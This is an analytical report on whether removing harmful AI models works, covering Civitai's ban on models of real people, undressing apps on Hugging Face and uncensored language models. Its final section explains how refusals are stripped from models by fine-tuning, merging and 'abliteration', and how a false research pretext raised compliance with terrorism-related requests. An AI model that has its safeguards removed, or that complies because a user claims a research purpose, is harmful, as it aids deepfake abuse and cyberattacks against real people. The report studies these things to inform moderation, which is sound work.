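The loss of on-site generation probably mattered less for abuse. Civitai's generator had let people use a model without downloading it, which helped those without a powerful computer. But the site already prohibited sexual pictures of real people, and the people Maiberg observed making such pictures generated them elsewhere. Removing these models from the generator therefore mostly affected people making innocuous pictures. Some of them lost useful models. The copies on Hugging Face included two models of Vladimir Putin, for example, which people might have used for satire.

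Creators also lost little income from the ban. By the end of 2024, models of real people had earned almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. The paid requests that Ghosh and colleagues studied offered around $5 or $6 each on average, so 323 of them would have come to less than $2,000. Some requesters discussed extra payments in the comments, but there is no record of those payments. Even so, few people can have made these models for the money. Status may have been a stronger motive, since Civitai had a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models. The archive offers nothing comparable, and its uploaders have to hide what they are posting.

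The ban's biggest effect may be on new models. An archive preserves old ones, but these become less useful over time because an adapter works only with a particular base model or its close relatives. Someone who switches to a better image generator needs a new adapter for each person depicted. When Flux appeared, people quickly made adapters for it. In December 2024, 44 percent of the Flux adapters that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted real people. If uploads had continued at that month's pace, Civitai would have gained nearly 29,000 models of real people in the year after the ban, several times as many as the archivists had saved by July 2025.

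The number of those models that now exist elsewhere is unknown. The prolific uploaders had the skill to keep making them and post them on another hub. Some misuse has also shifted to other methods. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make such images in private as the legal consequences of sharing them grow. Training an adapter still takes more effort than downloading one, and a model kept private has one user, while a published one might have had hundreds.

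Civitai's ban is also likely to work better for famous people than for private ones. Software can compare a model's sample pictures with photos of well-known actors, but Maiberg points out that it would not recognise a private person. If an uploader doesn't mention that a model depicts a classmate, the hub has no easy way to find out. Hawkins and colleagues proposed that hubs require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a person, but an uploader could avoid that check too by claiming the person is imaginary.

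### Rival hubs and a divided site

At least one other large hub, Tensor.Art, announced that it was also "temporarily" restricting models and posts involving pornography or real celebrities, again because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. If a large hub had welcomed the banned models instead, most of the ban's effect might have disappeared within weeks. Tensor.Art's restrictions may have lasted, since Kamachee and colleagues left it out of their search of model hubs a year later because it was actively moderating sexual content.

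Companies that handle card payments could pressure both hubs because both wanted to accept cards. Hubs that depend on card payments can't easily host material that another has banned, which may be why the archivists turned to Hugging Face, a general-purpose host where sexual content was a much smaller part of the business.

In August 2025, Civitai opened a version of its site limited to non-sexual content, and it later gave that version its own currency, which people could buy by card. The company presented this version as the option for users who needed card payments, so the May ban had apparently not restored card payments on the main site.

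According to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, Civitai moved its full catalogue and sexual content to a separate, cryptocurrency-only site in April 2026. Sogni is a competitor advertising for Civitai's customers, but Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* confirms that a second site was running. The move weakens the original reason for the ban, because card companies have less influence over a site that doesn't take card payments. Civitai also cited legal reasons, which still apply. No public count exists of models of real people on the new site, so it is unclear how effective the ban has been there.

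Traffic figures are scarce, but one Civitai adapter maker posted personal statistics in *Peaks, Policies, and Patterns*. Users generated about 245,700 images with this person's adapters on 24 April 2025, but only about 180,600 a day by early June. That is a fall of 26 percent, although the post gives it as 20 percent. It is poor evidence about the ban because the adapters adjusted things like lighting and did not depict real people, the decline had begun by 8 May, two weeks before the ban, and the starting point was the maker's best day ever. At most, it suggests that the earlier restrictions or the payment trouble made Civitai less busy in general.

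In the latest count, from May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for several terms often associated with abusive sexual images and found more than 29,000 models, most of them on Civitai. On Civitai, they searched only models that generate sexual content, while on Hugging Face they searched all image and video generators. They don't treat a match as proof of abuse, since some of the terms are ordinary words.

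The result can't show whether the ban worked, because nobody ran the same searches before it. It also isn't a count of models that break the ban, since a model that makes nude pictures of imaginary women could match the search terms without breaking it, and a model of a real actress, listed under her own name, might match none of them. The searches do suggest that the second file in the pair Maiberg described, which supplies the sexual content, was still easy to get a year after the ban.

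### Did people make fewer images?

No published study measures image generation before and after the ban. Hawkins and colleagues note that the hubs can't supply these figures because people run the models on their own machines. Wagner and Cetinic had records of 40 million pictures that users posted on Civitai, many listing the adapters used, but Civitai never allowed sexual pictures of real people and deleted the innocuous pictures of them in May.

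The closest substitute is Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's count of posts on three other sites, which happens to cover the four months after the ban. In that period, posting stayed above the predicted level in Website A's deepfake section and on 4chan's request board. If most people who made sexual deepfakes had depended on Civitai, the ban should have caused a visible drop. The ban may still have had a smaller effect, because posts might have risen faster had the models stayed up. People who had already downloaded the models could also have kept posting for months without noticing the ban.

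Other changes make later comparisons harder. At the end of July 2025, Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content, and Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would no longer be available in the site's generator. Wagner and Cetinic also mention a decision to restrict access to Civitai in the UK. Then tools that need no adapter became widespread. In January 2026, Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. The total number of fake nudes in 2026 would therefore be far above the 2025 level whatever Civitai had done.

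Downloads would be easier to compare. Models of real people on Civitai averaged about 570,000 downloads a month between the site's launch and the end of 2024. Hugging Face publishes monthly downloads for each model, and before the ban Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 200 models of real people on Hugging Face, with a combined 78,000 downloads a month. Adding up the 5,000 copies' downloads for July 2025 would have given a rough measure of their use and of how many users had followed the models to their new host.

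## Hugging Face: removing image models and undressing tools after complaints

When users moved thousands of models from Civitai to Hugging Face in 2025, Hugging Face did not ban models of real people. It removed some after journalists sent it links, but similar models were still on the site a year later. In July 2026, researchers found that apps on the site could also undress a person in an ordinary photo, without a model of that person. Hugging Face can switch off such an app for every user at once, which it can't do with a model that people have downloaded. It apparently hasn't disclosed how many it has switched off.

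### What the policy covers

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, according to the extracts in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas adds in its summary that uploaders must reduce the risk of others using their files to make child abuse or pro-terror material. That duty apparently doesn't cover sexual images of adults. The company can also remove content outside the listed categories, and promises to treat consent as "a core value" when it does.

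In July 2025, 404 Media pointed out that the policy didn't explicitly forbid models of real people. A model of an actress is not itself a sexual image, and its uploader may never make one. But the principle of consent in Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* also covers how people's identities are represented, which could apply to any model of a person who hadn't agreed to it. This gives moderators a lot of discretion.

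Removals at Hugging Face rely heavily on complaints. According to the company's *Moderation*, a user who reports a model gives a reason, and the site then opens a public discussion. This is useful when a model is faulty, because other users can join in, but a woman who reports a model that generates images of her may draw attention to it. She can email the company instead, but either way she first has to know that the model exists.

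Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the company's approach as weighing the tensions in each context, which makes it hard to predict what will stay up. In November 2023, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept models that did essentially the same for President Joe Biden. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said that the terms of a separate piece of software behind it ruled out political purposes, and that Hugging Face's own terms ruled out impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply equally to the Biden models.

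A few weeks earlier, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its site, so 404 Media questioned whether the company was enforcing its rules selectively. The timing is suspicious, but there is no direct evidence that the block influenced the removals. A hub that acts only on complaints could have removed the Xi models and left the Biden ones up without any political motive, if people complained only about the Xi models.

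The co-founder's second reason, impersonation without consent, is more awkward for the company. If it justified removing a singing Xi, it presumably also justified removing thousands of models of actresses in 2025, even without proof that people used them for pornography.

### The reuploaded models after July 2025

Hugging Face did not respond when 404 Media asked about the reuploaded models. They were still up more than a week after 404 Media's article came out, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published by the AI publication Transformer. Transformer also found dozens of models with filenames that openly described their pornographic purpose. One was for sexual images of an actress and made her look like a teenager. Many other copies had uninformative names that hid their purpose from moderators, but that can't explain why these models were still online.

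The model of the teenage-looking actress had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so somebody posted it well before Civitai's ban in May. Hawkins and colleagues had also found models of real people on Hugging Face before the ban. Most of the models Transformer saw in July seemed to come from the Civitai archive, but some of those on Hugging Face predated the ban and shouldn't count as displacement.

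Transformer sent Hugging Face links to all the models it had reviewed, and by 24 July the company had removed some of them. Several stayed up, including a video model of the same actress whose description mentioned her dress in a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face's head of communications asked people to report such content, but did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company was also looking for it.

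A few users had uploaded much of the collection, and Hugging Face left their accounts open. Transformer quickly found many more pornographic models from the same people. Closing a handful of accounts could have removed far more models than deleting those on a journalist's list, although the owners might have opened new accounts. The archivists were also faster than the moderators because their software uploaded models in batches. Some models had more than one copy on the hub, so users might still have been able to download a model after one copy was deleted.

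Hugging Face could also have looked for the models itself instead of waiting for complaints. The list of deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media included a digital fingerprint of each file, a code computed from its contents. A host that checked its own files against such a list could remove every exact copy. This check would miss altered copies and new models, but most of the 5,000 archived models were already known.

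The model of the teenage-looking actress was gone by June 2026, when Transformer published a second investigation, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Most of the uploaders from the first investigation still seemed to have accounts, but some or all of their content had disappeared. That suggests the removals went beyond the first few links, unless the users deleted the files themselves.

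Many similar models remained. One user had more than a dozen explicitly for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a top US judge. Transformer did not report when the user uploaded them, so they could have been there before the first removals or been added afterwards. Hugging Face again did not respond before publication.

These investigations relied on searches, and nobody appears to have counted the models of real people on Hugging Face before and after the removals, so we can't calculate a net reduction in files, let alone in images. There is decent evidence that sending Hugging Face a list of links gets some of them removed within days, but also that it left up similar models from the same people.

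### Why an app is easier to switch off than a file

People who download a model from Hugging Face have to run it on their own computers or rented ones (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's Spaces remove that obstacle because they are apps that people use in a browser while the model runs on a server. In an image-editing Space, the visitor uploads a photo, types an instruction and gets back a changed picture. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that Hugging Face had 1.5 million Spaces by July 2026. Some were openly for undressing people, free to use and powered by Hugging Face itself.

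This gives the host much more control. If Hugging Face shuts down a Space, the app stops working even for people who have already used it, because they never had a copy of the model. The host could also keep the Space running and block sexual results with a filter that visitors can't switch off, unlike the one in a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion.

After Hugging Face shuts down a Space, the model behind it may remain available for download, and anyone with the app's code could set it up again under another account or on another host. But they would have to pay for the computing power, and users would have to find the new app. Archivists could preserve Civitai's adapters by storing small files, whereas a free replacement for a popular Space would cost more to run with every image it generated.

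Undressing Spaces are also harder for victims to report. An actress can object to a model that depicts her, but an undressing Space works on anyone's photo, and a woman who finds a fake nude of herself usually can't tell which app made it. Hugging Face therefore has to test its apps itself or rely on outsiders to do it.

### What AI Forensics tested

On 25 June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model to look for safeguards in the code of those that produced images or video. About 3 percent checked the output, typically with Stable Diffusion's filter, and none checked the user's instruction or photo. According to a US senator's letter to the company (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), the audit covered nearly 500 Spaces, so 3 percent is about 15 apps.

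The 3 percent figure covers only safeguards that an app's author wrote into its code. Some models refuse sexual requests on their own, and some of the audited apps may have been unsuited to making nudes. The language model could also have misread some of the code. The low rate of filtering is therefore weak evidence of danger until someone tests what the models can do.

Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that came first in Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress the person, and seven complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the mainstream tools Gemini and ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

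Press accounts called the nine the most popular or most used tools, but they were ranked by relevance. Nine is also too few to estimate a rate for the whole hub. But the nine are probably the models a newcomer would reach first. The researchers did not try tricks to get the models to comply, so the two that did not comply might have done so with different wording.

To find out what people wanted from such apps, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that they did not present as sexual. Visitors could submit a photo and an instruction, but always got an error message, so the experiment produced no images. In a week it collected 1,081 unique requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

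The published percentages have different denominators, so the last two columns convert them to the same one.

| Type of request | Published figure | Approximate number | Share of all 1,081 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Undress or sexualise the person in the photo | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| Target a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
| Target a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 | 3.6% |

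*Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a follow-up note by Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), puts requests involving children at "up to 4.5%" of all queries. That is slightly below the 4.9% implied by the original study, and the note doesn't explain the difference.

About 95 percent of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise were women. Bouchaud and Semenzin say they don't know how many of the people in the photos were real, since some users may have uploaded AI-generated pictures. The 61 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of these requests that would have produced NCII.

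### How far the 73 percent goes

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 percent a lower bound because Spaces that advertise sexual content should attract even more sexual requests. That is reasonable for undressing apps, but the figure could easily be too high for image-editing Spaces in general. People whose sexual requests had failed elsewhere would have more reason to try an unfamiliar app than people who wanted to remove a background. Some visitors probably also reworded their requests and tried again after the error message. The researchers recorded no accounts or IP addresses, which protected visitors' privacy, but one person could therefore account for dozens of requests.

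Removing duplicates may also have raised the share of requests that were sexual. Ordinary requests tend to be short and standard, such as "remove background". If the researchers matched requests by text alone, they would have counted a hundred identical requests like this once, but counted every differently worded sexual request. They don't explain how they matched duplicates, so it is unclear whether this happened.

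Despite these problems, the experiment is better evidence of attempted misuse than a count of files. In one week, an ordinary-looking app received at least several hundred requests to sexualise the person in a photo.

Few of these requests targeted public figures, as Civitai's banned models had; only about one in 28 involved a recognisable person. Someone with a photo of a classmate can use an image-editing Space without finding or training an adapter. Deleting every celebrity model from Hugging Face would therefore not have affected most of these requests.

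Partial removal is less effective for undressing apps than for models of particular people, because the apps are much more interchangeable. If a hub removes all the models of one actress, a model of another actress is a poor substitute for someone who wants pictures of the first. But if Hugging Face removed six of seven similar undressing apps, many users could probably switch to the seventh without leaving the site.

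### Could the hub check its apps?

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and promised to work on it, according to press reports cited in the Joint Economic Committee's letter. It reportedly added that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

AI Forensics responded by building a detector, which it announced on 5 August in an update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). The detector sends test pictures to a Space and examines the images it returns. Bouchaud and Faddoul explain that it has to check both whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the person in the original photo. A check for nudity alone would also flag legal pornography of imaginary people.

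A detector can test most of the top trending image-editing Spaces without a person clicking through each one. Bouchaud and Faddoul reported that 83 percent of the top 55, or about 46, used the software framework Gradio, which lets another program send requests to an app. They were replying to the objection that a hub can't test Spaces automatically because each runs whatever code its author wrote.

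They admit that the detector needs an arbitrary cutoff for how similar two faces must be, can miss sexualised pictures in which the person stays dressed, and can't catch a fake of a celebrity made without an input photo. They ran it on Hugging Face and found "multiple" Spaces that could undress people, but didn't report how many or give an error rate.

The prototype doesn't fully answer Hugging Face's objection, which was about filtering everyone's prompts and pictures. The detector only tests an app from time to time. But periodic tests would be enough to find many of the apps that need action, and the company wouldn't have to read users' requests.

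If Hugging Face deleted a general image editor that failed the test, people who use it for ordinary edits would lose a useful tool. Such edits made up 27 percent of requests in the experiment. Hugging Face could instead require the app's author to check its output for sexual images that preserve the face in the photo. Apps that exist to undress people are an easier case, because the company's policy already prohibits sexual content made without consent.

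### Responses up to December 2026

AI Forensics published its study on 28 July 2026, after notifying Hugging Face. Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, soon referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reports of illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). On 30 July, the Commission said it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). The Commission also pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and to parts of the AI Act that were about to take effect.

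Also on 30 July, Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. She asked what checks a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of producing NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked how someone could report a tool that had been used to make images of them. She set a deadline of 20 August for the reply. Full answers would have supplied much of the missing data, but there appears to be no public reply.

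There also appears to be no public count of the Spaces that Hugging Face removed, or any record of whether they returned. The capable Spaces that AI Forensics found in August could have been ones the company had left up, new ones, or copies of ones it had removed. To tell these apart, someone would have to keep a dated list of Spaces and later check whether they were still up or had reappeared under other accounts. Repeating the experiment with test Spaces could show whether demand on the hub had changed.

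Later enforcement looks uneven too. In early October, Hugging Face removed a language model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks but left similar ones online, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face and keep it an open platform (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia also promised more support for safety and evaluation, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. That support could pay for the kind of testing AI Forensics proposed, but the promise was general.

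Euronews' *L'UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026) reported on 2 December that an EU ban on AI systems intended for making intimate images without consent had taken effect that day. Bouchaud and Semenzin expected the ban also to cover systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such images, which would matter more for general image editors than a ban on purpose-built undressing tools. The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on Spaces.

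## Uncensored language models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts thousands of uncensored models, which are language models altered to stop refusing harmful requests. Few removals of language models from the site are documented. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which imitated an abusive forum, but people had already posted copies elsewhere. The cyberattack model that it removed in October 2026 had close substitutes on the site. No published study appears to measure misuse before and after either removal. Such misuse would be harder to measure than fake nudes, because people can run language models in private and the output rarely appears where researchers could count it.

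### Training a model to refuse, and undoing it

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it to refuse requests they consider harmful, often by having people rate its answers. This further training changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned from the documents intact.

Anyone with a model's weights can train it again to stop refusing requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of training data for this, harmful answers and ordinary conversations with the refusals removed. People also merge an uncensored model with another model, and the merged model's refusal rate tends to fall between those of the two originals.

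A newer method, called abliteration, needs no retraining. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a pattern in the numbers chat models compute while processing a request that largely determined whether the models refused. Suppressing this pattern made models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise nearly always have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later research, summarised in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), suggests that refusal may involve several such patterns, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. An abliterated model may therefore still represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway.

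Removing a model's safeguards now takes little money or time. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) cites one team that stripped most safeguards from a large model for less than $200, and another that needed 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Both teams had to know how to train a model, but an automated tool released in late 2025 makes most of that skill unnecessary. The user types two lines of instructions and may wait only a few minutes, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

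The company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted about 89 new uncensored models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the tool and 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. People used the tool to make slightly more than half of the later models. They made the rest, roughly 155 a month, by other or unstated methods, so the tool probably explains much of the increase but not all of it.

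Newer models don't reliably resist having their refusals removed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent models with their predecessors after abliteration, one method of removing refusals. The newer OLMo model's refusal rate on the test requests was 37 percentage points higher than the older one's. For Qwen, Gemma and Mistral Small, the differences ranged from −1 to +11 points, within the margin of error of about 15. A different removal method left the older Gemma refusing 27 percent of requests and the newer one less than 1 percent. A person with the original weights can often replace a deleted version the same day, unless safeguards that resist retraining work better on language models than they have so far on image models.

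This is less true of the largest models, which nobody can alter or run on a home computer. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, calls that a logistical barrier, because someone with enough hardware could offer an altered model as a public online service. Shutting down such a service would cut off all its users at once, as with a Space.

### GPT-4chan in 2022

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model that had not been trained to refuse requests. He used 3.3 million threads from 4chan's politics board, where racist and antisemitic posts are common, and then let bots post the model's output there. By his count, they wrote about 15,000 posts in one day, more than a tenth of the board's total. In June 2022 he released a video about the project and put the model on Hugging Face.

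Hugging Face at first left the model up but switched off the feature that let visitors try it on the page. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, explained that the model came with clear warnings and that researchers could learn from it, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). As criticism from AI researchers grew, the company hurriedly built a way to restrict access and soon blocked all downloads. Its notice on the page listed hate speech, harassment and fake news as examples of misuse.

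By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere and shared the links (The Gradient, 2022). A Hugging Face employee later wrote that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to delay the release until it had stronger safeguards. A delay would have prevented the downloads that made the copies possible. Blocking the model afterwards mostly affected people who hadn't yet downloaded it and didn't see the links.

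Kilcher challenged his critics to name one concrete harm that the model had caused, or a likely one that GPT-J couldn't also have caused. The Gradient replied that a ready-made hate-speech model saves a lot of work for someone who can program but knows little about AI, and that a lack of documented harm after a few days proves very little. If Kilcher was right that GPT-J could do the same harm, removing the model achieved little, because GPT-J stayed available. The Gradient's argument implies that the removal deterred some people, at least until they found a copy.

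This would have been an unusually easy case to study, because the output appeared in public. A researcher could have looked for similar bots on 4chan and other forums over the following months, but nobody seems to have done so. The silence of Kilcher's own bots afterwards isn't evidence about the takedown's effect, because he had limited how long they ran and kept their code private.

### The model removed in October 2026

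In July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. Its policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that never refuses can do some of these things even if nobody designed it to, so it is unclear whether the policy bans most uncensored models. The model that Hugging Face removed in early October was a clearer case, because its maker had named it for offensive cyber operations.

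The same maker still had another uncensored version of the same base model on the site in November, and claimed it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Other accounts offered models openly intended for attacks, including one whose makers claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. It also removed only some of the image models that Transformer reported to it.

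Even the unaltered base model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was a fairly good substitute for the altered version. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. They published this for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own models closed and so has an interest in the comparison. If the figures are roughly right, the altered version mainly saved attackers some effort.

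That effort may still matter. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering a stripped model to everybody is different. A beginner looking for an attack tool would also notice a model with an obvious name first. But if Hugging Face acts only on obvious names, makers have a reason to choose vaguer ones and can leave the models unchanged.

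### Counts, downloads and compliance

Several groups have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues started with a small set of known ones and found others through links between models and training data. Sokhansanj searched names and descriptions for words suggesting that a model was uncensored, and 10a Labs combined a similar search with an AI classifier. *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, published by the security company ThreatDown in July 2026, counts models whose makers had labelled them as lacking safeguards.

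| Count | Date or period | Files | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Up to March 2025 | 11,598 | About 179 million since publication |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million since publication |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Not given |
| WYSU, abliterated models only | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Not given |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Over 6,000 | 22 million in 30 days |

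The counts differ mainly because the groups defined an uncensored model differently. The total of 179 million downloads is the number of files multiplied by 15,461, the average per file that Lin and colleagues report. Their ten most downloaded models account for 85 million, or 47 percent. These include GPT-J and other general-purpose models whose developers never trained them to refuse, so the total greatly overstates demand for models deliberately modified to remove refusals. Sokhansanj's total is closer to that demand, although the search also included role-play models, some of which may still refuse harmful requests.

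The growth of uncensored models is clearer than how widely they are used. WYSU reports about 600 abliterated models in 2024, a tenth of the number in May 2026. ThreatDown found that makers published 75 new models in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. The 22 million downloads in one month equal about half of all the downloads Sokhansanj recorded up to September 2025. Download counts are an imprecise measure of how many people downloaded the models, because Hugging Face counts a model again each time someone fetches it for a new machine.

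Tests confirm that the modified models mostly comply with unsafe requests, as their makers promise. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The modified models complied 80.0 percent of the time and the unmodified ones 19.2 percent. About 3 percent of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the modification did little obvious damage. Lin and colleagues used a larger sample and found compliance rates of 69 percent for modified models and 23 percent for unmodified ones, though they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, even if it was useless.

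Hadley's tests for Tech Against Terrorism covered 27 models, including two uncensored ones that complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests related to terrorism. When the testers changed the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research, compliance across the sample rose from 17 to 42 percent. A person who loses access to an uncensored model can therefore sometimes get the same answer from an ordinary one by lying about the reason. This limits what any removal could achieve, although 42 percent is still much less than 89 or 100.

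### Would removing a few accounts matter?

Downloads are concentrated in a few accounts. Of the 1,303 accounts that Sokhansanj found, five supplied 60.6 percent of the recorded downloads and twenty supplied 85.8 percent. (The figure in the abstract, "over 60%" for the top 5 percent of accounts, must be a mistake, because 5 percent would be about 65 accounts and the top twenty alone exceed that share by far.) Closing the top five accounts would interrupt most downloads, at least for a while.

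How long the interruption lasted would depend on what those accounts do. 10a Labs distinguishes between makers, who remove the refusals, and redistributors, who compress the results so that they run on ordinary computers. Three redistributors published 52 percent of the compressed copies. Others could do the same work as long as the makers' models stay up, since compression is largely automated and at least 1,011 accounts had published a compressed model.

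The makers are more scattered. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61 percent of them had published only one. A few accounts still stand out, including one whose 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people. That is more than nine copies per original, compared with an average of 2.4. Removing that account's models before anyone had copied them would have prevented many more files than removing 192 models at random, but removing them now would leave the copies online.

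How much the copies contribute to use is less clear. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5 percent of files but only 10.1 percent of downloads, which would suggest they are fairly unimportant. But one account that 10a Labs lists as a redistributor had 21.5 percent of the downloads Sokhansanj counted. Sokhansanj's method also treated unlabelled models as uncompressed, and many compressed models were probably unlabelled.

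Large redistributors also convert many ordinary models. One of the top three had more than 26,000 models on Hugging Face, and 10a Labs counted 364 of them as uncensored copies. Hugging Face could delete those 364 and leave the account's other models available, but it would have to check the files one by one or trust their labels.

After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 uncensored copies, about 11 percent of the total. This was close to a test of a takedown, though 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them. It says the models persist as copies elsewhere, but not how many of the 936 were still available from another account or whether downloads of those alternatives rose. Without these figures, we can't tell whether the disappearance reduced use of the models or moved it to other copies.

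Copies on other hubs would also weaken the effect of a larger removal. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33 percent, on at least one of five other platforms. Most were there because smaller hubs routinely copy material from Hugging Face, not because a takedown had displaced them. WYSU reports that the developer of the automated tool is preparing to keep it available in case hubs start removing abliterated models.

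If Hugging Face deleted all 3,471 models once and then stopped, makers would replace them in about ten months at a rate of 338 originals a month. To keep the number down, it would also have to block new uploads, as Civitai did with models of real people. So far it has mostly used labels. Lin and colleagues found that 16.5 percent of the models they studied carried a warning that the content was unsuitable for some audiences, but anyone could still download the labelled models.

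The best evidence that restrictions could reduce use comes from the apps that people build on these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on GitHub. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the rise began months before the automated tool increased the supply of models. The rise coincided with the growth of a service that installs models with a single command, which appears in the instructions for 43 percent of the projects. Direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14 percent. Developers seem to use whatever is easiest to install, so removing a model from the easiest source might reduce its use even if copies remained elsewhere. However, this evidence is only a correlation, and language models were becoming more popular generally over the same period.

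### Lawful uses and private harm

An uncensored language model has a wider range of uses than an adapter trained to draw one actress. The same model can help write a horror story or a phishing email. Lin and colleagues identified the models' purposes from descriptions and tags. General uncensored content was the most common, on 44 percent of models, followed by sexual role-play on 30 percent. Offensive cybersecurity appeared on less than 4 percent. The researchers class all of these as malicious, but sexual fiction about adults is lawful in many countries. Some of the role-play they found involved children, which is a much stronger reason for removal.

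Estimates of how often people build harmful apps vary widely. 10a Labs classed 25 percent of the GitHub projects it studied as explicitly malicious, while Lin and colleagues found only 14 of 229, or 6 percent, and considered most of the others benign. Lin's team had two security professionals read the projects, whereas 10a Labs used an AI classifier and didn't check a sample by hand. The two groups were also looking for different things, since Lin's 14 were all for sexual role-play or storytelling. Neither percentage gives the share of users who do harm, because a project may have one user or thousands.

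Security researchers have a good reason to want fewer refusals, because they often have to discuss attacks in detail. While investigating an intrusion by AI agents in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. Boudier (2026) reports in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that this failed, and ThreatDown explains that the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a Chinese open-weight model, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Because that model was a standard release, the episode is better evidence for keeping open models available than for hosting uncensored ones.

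The tool's developer claims that most demand for uncensored models comes from legitimate research, according to a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article, 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. No figures accompany the claim, and the amount of sexual role-play makes it doubtful. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn", and favours ways of customising a model that leave some safeguards in place. A hub could also restrict a model to verified researchers, which is roughly what Hugging Face tried with GPT-4chan before blocking it.

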